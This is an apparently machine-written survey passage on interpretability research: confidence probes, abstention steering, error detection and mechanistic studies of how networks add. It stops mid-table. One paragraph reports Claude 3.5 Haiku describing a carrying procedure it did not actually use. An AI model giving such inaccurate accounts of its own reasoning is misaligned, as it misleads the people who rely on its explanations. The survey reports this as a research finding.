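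$$\text{logits} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U(h + a n)}{\|h + a n\|} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U h}{\|h + a n\|}$$

A more active neuron increases the denominator but doesn't change the numerator, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. If the denominator doubles, a gap of 3 between two logits becomes 1.5. With only two candidates, the leading token's probability then falls from 95% to 82%, but it is still the more likely token.

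Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion weights. When they ablated the neurons while holding the rescaling factor fixed, most of the effect on entropy disappeared, which confirms that the neurons work through the rescaling. In repeated passages, which models continue very confidently, the neurons increased entropy and so reduced the loss from occasional confident mistakes. This mechanism explains how a model can hedge at a single token, but not where it gets its information about whether to hedge or whether that information is reliable.

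### Reading correctness from activations

Recent correctness probes make the same kind of prediction as P(IK) but leave the model's weights unchanged. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model for predicting news events. Eternis, which built the model, employs some of the paper's authors. Given a question and retrieved news articles, the model reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a probability. The probes combined one layer's activations across many token positions to predict whether the answer would prove right.

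Probes already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, though this doesn't show whether the model had also settled on its answer by then. Later activations added little. The selected probe read activations late in the reasoning. For this model, it ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated probability (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758), but it was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. When the model stated 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

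Results on other models favoured probing more. On GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe scored 0.783 and stated confidence scored 0.691. The probe kept a clear lead after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had revealed a probability. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's lead was uncertain after a similar check, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111.

Probes have also been less useful for finding where a chain of thought goes wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, on hard mathematics problems. They took chains that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them at many points, and had the model continue several times from each point. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. Some chains were near misses, where the model could still recover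 at every point tested. In others, the chance of recovery dropped to 10% or less partway through and stayed there. They treated the step where this drop happened as the failing step.

A probe trained to predict whether final answers were right scored 0.81 at both model sizes. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B. The probe's lead was therefore smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum evidence that the activations add information. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe also classified as correct 81% of the 8B model's chains with a failing step, compared with 47% of its near misses. Using the same activations, a second probe with a different training design ranked these two groups in the opposite order, so the order depends on the probe's training.

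Locating the failing step was harder still. It usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through a chain for the 4B model, so a rule based only on the chain's length works well. A probe trained to find the step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs on 2,289 new chains. An average of five probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain some further information. The labels could also be too noisy to reveal it, because they are based on only 4 to 16 continuations from each point.

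### When the questions change

Small changes to a task can ruin a correctness probe, which predicts whether a model will answer correctly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, then changed details that should not affect the answers. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.955, which fell to 0.627 when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. In another task, the model had to work out which of two people received something. Rephrasing the prompts lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

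Huang and colleagues instead start with variables that causal experiments have shown the model uses, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. They copy the variable's activation from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change to match the copied value, they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. They reason that a model that still computes the variable properly is probably still following the procedure that worked before.

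This method did best on 8 of the 10 alterations and scored 0.856 on the lira prompts. An ordinary probe trained on the same causal variable scored 0.693 there, so choosing a better place to probe accounts for only part of the gain. Researchers must also discover the mechanism before they can use the method. On the unaltered questions of a multi-subject exam, where researchers know little about how the model reaches its answers, the method did slightly worse than the model's output probabilities.

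Other changes to the test questions hurt probes less. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on mathematics problems and tested it on harder competitions, where it scored 0.894 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.752 for a score computed from the model's token probabilities. The probe read the activation after the whole written solution, just before the final answer, so it had much more information available than a probe at the end of a prompt. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera, the forecasting probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140, which was still lower than the 0.178 for stated confidence.

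Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it to other languages with no further training. On a set of open-ended questions, the probe for Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of 0.82 in both French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English, compared with 0.78 in English for a probe trained on English. The probe relied mostly on the middle layers, where activations for different languages overlap most. Calibration transferred less predictably than ranking, partly because the model's accuracy varied by language.

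### Letting the model decline to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their confidence by letting them abstain from answering. It tested four models in four phases, using 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers calculated a calibrated confidence by taking the probability of the chosen option and correcting its scale using a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, this meant dividing the logits by 4.1, since its raw probabilities were far too extreme. To measure the model's verbal, or stated, confidence, they showed it its answer in a separate run and asked for a rating on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

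The second phase added the option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was 77%. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. Confidence alone still left much unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1 (perfect prediction).

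The third phase used steering to test whether confidence affects abstention. GPT-4o's activations are not public, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two sets, then added or subtracted this direction at the last token before the answer on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect peaked around layer 31 of 62.

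This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers built it from the gap between the probabilities of answering and abstaining, so it may partly be a direction for abstaining. Their follow-up analysis has a similar problem. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, measured as the change in the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. But Gemma always picks the most probable option, so that gap determines whether it abstains.

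In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a threshold $T$, which ranged from 0 to 100%. A model that followed this perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining when $T$ equalled its confidence $C$. GPT-4o's behaviour instead fitted a switching point of roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where $T_{50}$ is the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. At 80% confidence, $T_{50}$ was about 46%, so GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. The corresponding figure was about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen 80B and 76% for DeepSeek 671B. Confidence from the first phase and the instructed threshold had similar effects on GPT-4o's decisions, so it was combining the two, though not in the way the prompt described.

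Prompt wording mattered a great deal. Gemma rarely abstained under GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore describe models that do abstain, under prompts that elicit abstention.

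### Acting on a signal that tracks the truth weakly

Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma's activation at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 39% of the variance in its verbal confidence and 58% in its calibrated confidence. A probe for whether the answer was right had an AUROC of only 0.59. After accounting for both kinds of confidence, this probe's score predicted abstention no better than chance, so there was no evidence that Gemma's decisions drew on any knowledge of correctness beyond its confidence.

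A model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In an invented example, a model would get 100 questions right and 100 wrong, and it has high confidence on 60 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones. If the model answers only when its confidence is high, then confidence determines every decision, and an experimenter who switches it between high and low will change the decision. Yet the AUROC is only 0.575, and abstaining when confidence is low raises accuracy on the answered questions only from 50% to 57%. A steering experiment can therefore show that confidence controls the model's behaviour without showing that it predicts correctness well.

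All four models show the same separation. The last two columns of this table use the measure of fit from the second phase and include the controls for difficulty, topic and available information.

| Model | AUROC for correctness, verbal | AUROC for correctness, calibrated | Fit to abstention, verbal | Fit to abstention, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.175 | 0.143 |
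| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.147 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.125 | 0.121 |

Verbal confidence was the poorer guide to the truth in every model, and barely better than guessing in Gemma. Even so, it predicted abstention about as well as calibrated confidence did, and each added information that the other lacked. (The calibrated AUROCs come from the main test questions. On the questions used to set the scale, Kumaran and colleagues report much higher values, including 0.90 for GPT-4o.)

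A model's confidence can track the truth poorly because a strong association in its training data may be false. If text about a prize often mentions the wrong scientist, a model may produce that name as readily as a correct one. How well confidence tracks the truth also depends on the questions. In a separate study, Gemma's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

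Something besides measured confidence affects abstention. Gemma's activations before the answer predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. They do not know what this extra information is.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked when a model computes the confidence it reports. The model might review the question and answer only when someone requests a rating, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. The researchers compared activations at the newline token right after the answer and the colon token right before the rating. A transformer's attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the newline cannot depend on the later request.

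Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence changed its rating most at layers 21 to 25 when applied at the newline, and at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the final colon. Steering at the token after the newline had no effect.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which reduced Gemma's rating to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the newline in a single layer partly recovered the rating, with the largest recovery at layer 25. Restoring the activation at the final colon recovered nearly all of the rating, but only after layer 30. The near-complete recovery is unsurprising because the model produces its rating directly from that position.

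To test whether the newline stores confidence or just the content of the answer, the researchers replaced its activation in a high-confidence question with the one from a low-confidence question. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects.

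To trace how the information moves, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens in a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking its direct attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. This fits a sequence in which information moves from the answer to the newline, and later from the newline to the colon.

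The effects are moderate, though, and each block left most ratings unchanged. With the longer original prompt, blocking the path from the newline to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled through some of the hundred or more tokens in between. Those tokens could also attend to the answer and help evaluate it after the request, so storage at the newline is probably the main route but not the only one. The researchers found the same role for the newline in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics questions, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, ablating the newline alone did little, because tokens throughout the chain of thought also carried information about confidence.

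The stored value contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the newline's activation explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer did not affect the rating, although steering there strongly affected abstention. This makes sense because the model chooses whether to abstain before it has written an answer, but can use the finished answer when it rates its confidence. A model can therefore use different internal signals to decide whether to answer and to report its confidence.

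### Noticing a mistake

The same newline also helps models detect their errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged whether each answer was correct and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

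A probe on the newline predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of behavioural measures, including stated confidence and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. Both figures measure how well Gemma's verdict on its answer can be predicted, not whether the answer is right. The comparison is more informative when limited to wrong answers. The probe distinguished the errors Gemma would flag from those it would miss with an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.715 for the behavioural measures, so Gemma had largely formed its verdict before the prompt asked for one.

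The newline also gave some indication of which errors Gemma could fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural measures did no better than chance. The probe's AUROC was between 0.813 and 0.858 when Gemma was given wrong answers it had not written.

Patching provided causal evidence. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the next token recovered none of it, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too. Ablating the newline alone had no effect, but it weakened the ability when the researchers also ablated the answer's last token. The two positions appear to carry overlapping information, so the newline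 is enough for much of the judgement but isn't necessary. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this.

### Question difficulty or the model's own state

A probe might predict errors just by recognising the kind of question, without detecting the model's confidence in its answer. Some questions are harder than others for almost any model, and some topics produce more mistakes.

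This explanation could account for several of the results above. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when its articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% when they did not, so a probe at the end of the prompt could predict correctness well by detecting useful articles. For chains of thought, simple features of the text predicted correctness almost as well as activations did. The multilingual datasets contain the same questions in every language, so a probe that had learned which topics are hard would also transfer between languages.

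The abstention study has better controls. Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before it read the options, did not predict its confidence at all. Confidence still affected abstention after the researchers accounted for question difficulty and topic. But the control for topic was incomplete because its ten summary measures captured only 23% of the variation in the numerical representation of the questions.

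In the error-detection study, the researchers controlled for difficulty by training a P(IK) probe to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer each question. The newline still helped predict whether Gemma would change a wrong answer and whether the change would succeed. They also report that the P(IK) probe and the error probe read almost perpendicular directions, but this is weak support. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and two such probes can still give correlated scores. Controlling for difficulty also doesn't rule out surface features of the answer, such as its length or whether it is a name or a date.

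Changing the answer while keeping the question the same is the most direct way to tell whether a model's confidence reflects the question's difficulty or an evaluation of the answer. When the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers from other sources, it rejected unrelated ones far more reliably than plausible ones. A judgement based only on the question could not vary with the answer. The patching experiments also suggest that the model evaluates the answer, because corrupting the answer while leaving the question intact destroyed both the confidence rating and the ability to detect errors.

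How hard a question is also depends partly on the model. Gemma's success rates on individual questions correlated at only 0.44 with GPT-4o's, so a signal that predicts what is hard for Gemma must contain some information specific to Gemma. To measure how much, one could test whether Gemma's activations predict Gemma's errors better than another model's activations do when both models read the same questions and answers.

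## Addition by algorithm and by rules of thumb

A confidence signal evaluates an answer that the model has reached by some other means. Arithmetic is useful for studying how models reach answers, because there are several known procedures for adding two numbers and researchers can compare a network's activations with each. Small networks trained only on addition follow such procedures closely. Language models that learned to add from ordinary text use messier methods, and researchers disagree about whether these count as algorithms.

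### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, with sums that wrap around at 113. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

It adds by rotation. Imagine a clock face with 113 hours, where the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$ and $w = 2\pi/113$, or about 3.19 degrees. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

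$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The angles for 50 and 80 are 159.3 and 254.9 degrees. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965), or about 0.59, and its sine is (0.354)(−0.261) + (−0.935)(−0.965), or about 0.81. These are the coordinates of the point at 54.2 degrees, which is the position of 17. The wrapping around needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

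The network must then turn this point into a score for each possible answer $c$. It uses a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For each $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so the output weights can contain them. The score is 1 when $c$ is 17 and lower for every other number, but on this one circle 18 scores 0.998, so the two are almost tied. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart instead of one. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores −1.97.

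Several interventions confirm that the network works this way. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. The feedforward block passes on its results along ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. Deleting those directions raised the loss to 5.27 on the natural-log scale, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 feedforward units with formulas that each use a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. The circular representation can therefore be decoded, the network uses it, and it works on pairs that were not in the training data. However, the network handles only a small range of numbers and has no token for 114.

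### A second way round the circle

Similar networks can learn different procedures for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums that wrap around at 59. Some used the rotation method, which the paper calls the clock. Others used a method called the pizza, because it depends on which slice of the circle a point falls in.

An ordinary 12-hour clock is enough to show how the pizza method works. The network averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them. For 1 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 2. For 8 and 8, it is 8 itself, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the midpoint of every such pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to identify the line. Its score for an answer $c$ is

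$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are opposite each other, this distance is zero and the method fails. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock. The centre lies on every line, so it can't be used to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by running several copies of the method on circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91.4% of the time.

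When Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock method because it has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do. Networks with weak attention or wide layers tended to learn the pizza method because it needs only absolute values, which a feedforward block can compute easily. Many networks learned neither method, and only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles, although networks without circles could also reach perfect accuracy.

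The number of circles varies too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. So even on a task this simple, we can learn little about a network's method from the fact that its answers are perfect.

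### Carrying the one

Modular addition involves no carrying. In ordinary addition, carrying is the hard part for a network that writes the leading digit first. In 457 + 548 = 1005, the leading 1 appears only because 7 + 8 produces a carry that passes through the next two columns. Changing 548 to 542 makes the sum 999, so the last digit of the question affects every digit of the answer.

An earlier one-layer model determined whether each column produced a carry from that column's digits alone. It was right 99% of the time but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, answering 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later studied 46 small models, most with two or three layers, that add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Each digit was a separate token, and the training data included extra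 examples of long carries. Of these models, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million questions.

From the internals of the accurate models, Quirke and colleagues derived a procedure that handles long carries from left to right. It gives each column one of three labels: 1 if the two digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U (for uncertain) if they add up to exactly 9, because such a column produces a carry only if it receives one. The units column receives no carry, so it is never uncertain. The procedure then combines neighbouring labels with one rule, where $X$ is the label on the left:

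$$\text{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For 457 + 548, the hundreds digits add up to 9 (U), the tens digits to 9 (U) and the units digits to 15 (1). Combining U with U gives U, and combining that with 1 gives 1, so the hundreds column produces a carry and the answer begins with 1. The tens and units labels also combine to give 1, which means a carry enters the hundreds column. That column totals 9 + 1 = 10, so the model writes 0 as the next digit. The tens column also totals 10 with the carry from the units, so its digit is 0, and the units digit is 5.

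Quirke and colleagues searched every accurate model for components that could do each of these jobs. In all 27 accurate models that could add, they found components for every job, in an order that would allow each component to use the results it needs. Such a search could find components that only appear to do these jobs, so they also ran ablations. In a 5-digit model, they kept the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, and replaced the rest with average values. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, whereas it kept none with 48 random components. In a harsher test, which replaced the other components with activations from different questions, it kept 62%.

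Quirke and colleagues also patched the carry itself in four of the models. Altering only the carry that decided a particular digit changed that digit and no others, and control patches that left the carry the same had no effect. This is strong evidence that the models compute carries and use them. In the written procedure, the model has settled all the carries by the time it reads the equals sign. In the tests, however, the actual models worked out each column's own carry early but resolved chains of carries only as they wrote the answer. The researchers also could not show that any single attention head selects the column that decides the carry.

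Redundancy made the components hard to find. Some of the models could both add and subtract. When the researchers kept only the components they had identified in one 6-digit model, it retained about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. They had missed about ten attention heads that delivered the "borrow", the equivalent of a carry in subtraction. Ablating any one of these heads had almost no effect because the others did the same job, but restoring all of them brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%. Many components were used for both operations. In one model built around an existing addition network, 88% of the inherited components contributed to addition and 83% to subtractions with positive answers.

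### How language models add

Language models' training data isn't designed to teach long carries, and many models also represent a number such as 226 as a single token, so they have no separate digits to line up in columns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where the feedforward blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of this computation.

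Most of these units behave like rules of thumb. For 226 − 68 = 158, one unit in Llama 3 8B becomes active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different simple patterns in the inputs or the result, such as an even first number. No single unit identifies 158, but many of them raise its score a little, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important units as following at least one such rule, and call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

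The researchers tested this by switching off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and fell more on questions that fit the rule than on others. Then they used only the numbers in a question and its correct answer to predict which units the model would need. Switching off those units reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the predicted units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The categories are less certain than the causal effect, because the researchers defined the rules themselves and assigned a unit to a rule when their patterns overlapped by more than 60%.

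Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at two of the same models, together with Llama 3.1 8B, and described what they found as an algorithm. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J got right 80.5% of the time and Llama 98.0%. The models represented a number $a$ by its size and by its position on four circles:

$$\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

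A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, because 6, 16 and 26 all fall at the same point, and the circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers gave it a sum such as 36 + 59 and replaced the activation for the first number with one reconstructed from another number's nine helix coordinates. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the full activation. Using a standard method of compressing activations to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and using a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

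Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by a version of the clock method. In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then do the addition by turning them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert this helix into scores for the possible answers. The researchers could not isolate how the addition step works. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama, which may also use other methods.

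The circles appear to make up for imprecision in how GPT-J represents a number's size. The numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost perfectly along a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but their positions on it are not precise enough to tell 95 from 94. Adding numbers using only these positions gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar split in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path was approximate, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits and contained what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

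When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how Claude computed the answer in this version of the question, and found the same two paths and no sign of the carrying it described. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to do it. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its internals, even when the method it describes would give the right answer.

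The model also used its memorised last-digit table outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 plus 9 became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

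### When rules of thumb add up to an algorithm

The "bag of heuristics" and "helix" accounts of language models may partly describe the same units. A unit that responds to even numbers is responding to one position on the circle with period 2, and a unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 gives a rough estimate of the result's size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features matter but consider them only part of a larger collection of rules.

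The more important disagreement is about whether a collection of rules can be an algorithm. "The answer ends in 5" and "the answer is between 91 and 100" are both heuristics. Neither determines the answer alone, but together they leave only 95. If a model always gets both right, using the same steps for every pair of numbers, then the combination is an algorithm for that range by the definition used here. A procedure that adds up many pieces of weak evidence can also be an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network combines evidence from five circles, each of which barely separates 17 from some of the wrong answers.

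What matters is whether the rules cover every case, and mistakes are the best evidence about that because different procedures fail in different ways:

- A model that ignores chains of carries should fail on sums like 555 + 446 and do well on others.
- A model that combines a rough size with an exact last digit should make errors of 10. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.
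- A model with a patchwork of rules should have weak spots wherever the rules happen to be missing or inaccurate, including on sums that are easy by any standard method.

GPT-J's mistakes look most like the second kind. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the final stage, where the scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. If they are right, GPT-J has a systematic procedure but carries it out imprecisely.

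Llama 3 8B's errors seem to come from the rules themselves. The questions it got wrong had slightly more units whose rules applied than the questions it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. Those units gave less total support to the right answer because some stayed inactive when their rule applied and others supported the right number only weakly. The difference was small, however, and a poorly executed algorithm could also produce it.

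Both studies used only numbers that fit in one token, so they don't settle what would happen with longer numbers. Both note that a model that reads digits separately may need a different method. Carrying is the obvious test for such models, and two papers from 2026 suggest that it remains a weak point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cites strong evidence that carries are difficult even for frontier reasoning models. It argues that this casts doubt on the addition circuits researchers have found so far, because an account of addition that leaves out carrying may describe only a side effect of the real computation.

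*The Shape of Addition* (2026) cites work in which models look only a short way ahead for carries. Its own proposal is that a model tracks a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it, with some noise, to get a digit. This potential can be pictured as the sum of the last two digits of each number, divided by 100. For 57 + 42 it is 0.99, so there is no carry, and for 57 + 43 it is 1.00, so there is one. A small amount of noise could confuse these two sums, but 57 + 12 would be safe. If this is right, errors should cluster near such boundaries, and a model could appear reliable on random sums while failing on the few near a boundary.

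Random questions rarely provide that test. In 10-digit addition, Quirke and colleagues report that the longest chains of carries occur in about 3 in 10,000 questions, so they had to add more of them to the training data. A model could fail on every such question and still score 99.97%. The wider dispute about whether models reason or match patterns has the same difficulty, because high average accuracy is compatible with both.

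### Progress before the loss falls

Nanda and colleagues' network is also the clearest case of grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples. It memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its loss on new pairs did not fall sharply until about pass 9,400. Because the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could see what happened in between.

They used two measures. The first was the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output. It began to fall while the ordinary loss on new pairs was still flat, so the circular method was already taking shape. The second was the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. It rose over the same period, which means the network was coming to rely on the circles even for sums it had memorised. The jump came afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised. This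 was caused by weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the circular method, since that method needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked, and with enough training data there was no delay.

These measures could not have predicted the jump, because the researchers learned which frequencies to track from the finished network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the network's final set of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

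Grokking depends on repeating the same training examples, so it doesn't show whether hidden progress also occurs without memorisation. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, using ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search, and 18,544 training runs that never repeated an example. On six tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell steeply. The same pattern appeared within single runs.

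Naidu and colleagues trained probes for the intermediate values that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition or the queue of points still to visit in a graph search. The probes could read many of these values before the loss began to fall, and more accurately than probes on networks with random weights. The researchers call these early-readable values quiet features. Other values became readable only during or after the fall.

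Binary addition shows how a network can learn something useful without any improvement in its loss. Each digit of the answer depends on one bit from each number and the carry bit, and it is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1. A network that uses only the carry and one of the other bits can't predict the digit better than chance, so its loss stays at 1 bit. Once it also uses the third bit, the loss can drop to zero. Because the loss itself is flat before this drop, the choice of measure cannot explain the sudden improvement.

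Naidu and colleagues tested whether the networks use these features by removing the direction that each probe reads. The table shows the resulting drop in binary addition accuracy, in percentage points, minus the drop from removing a random direction.

| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
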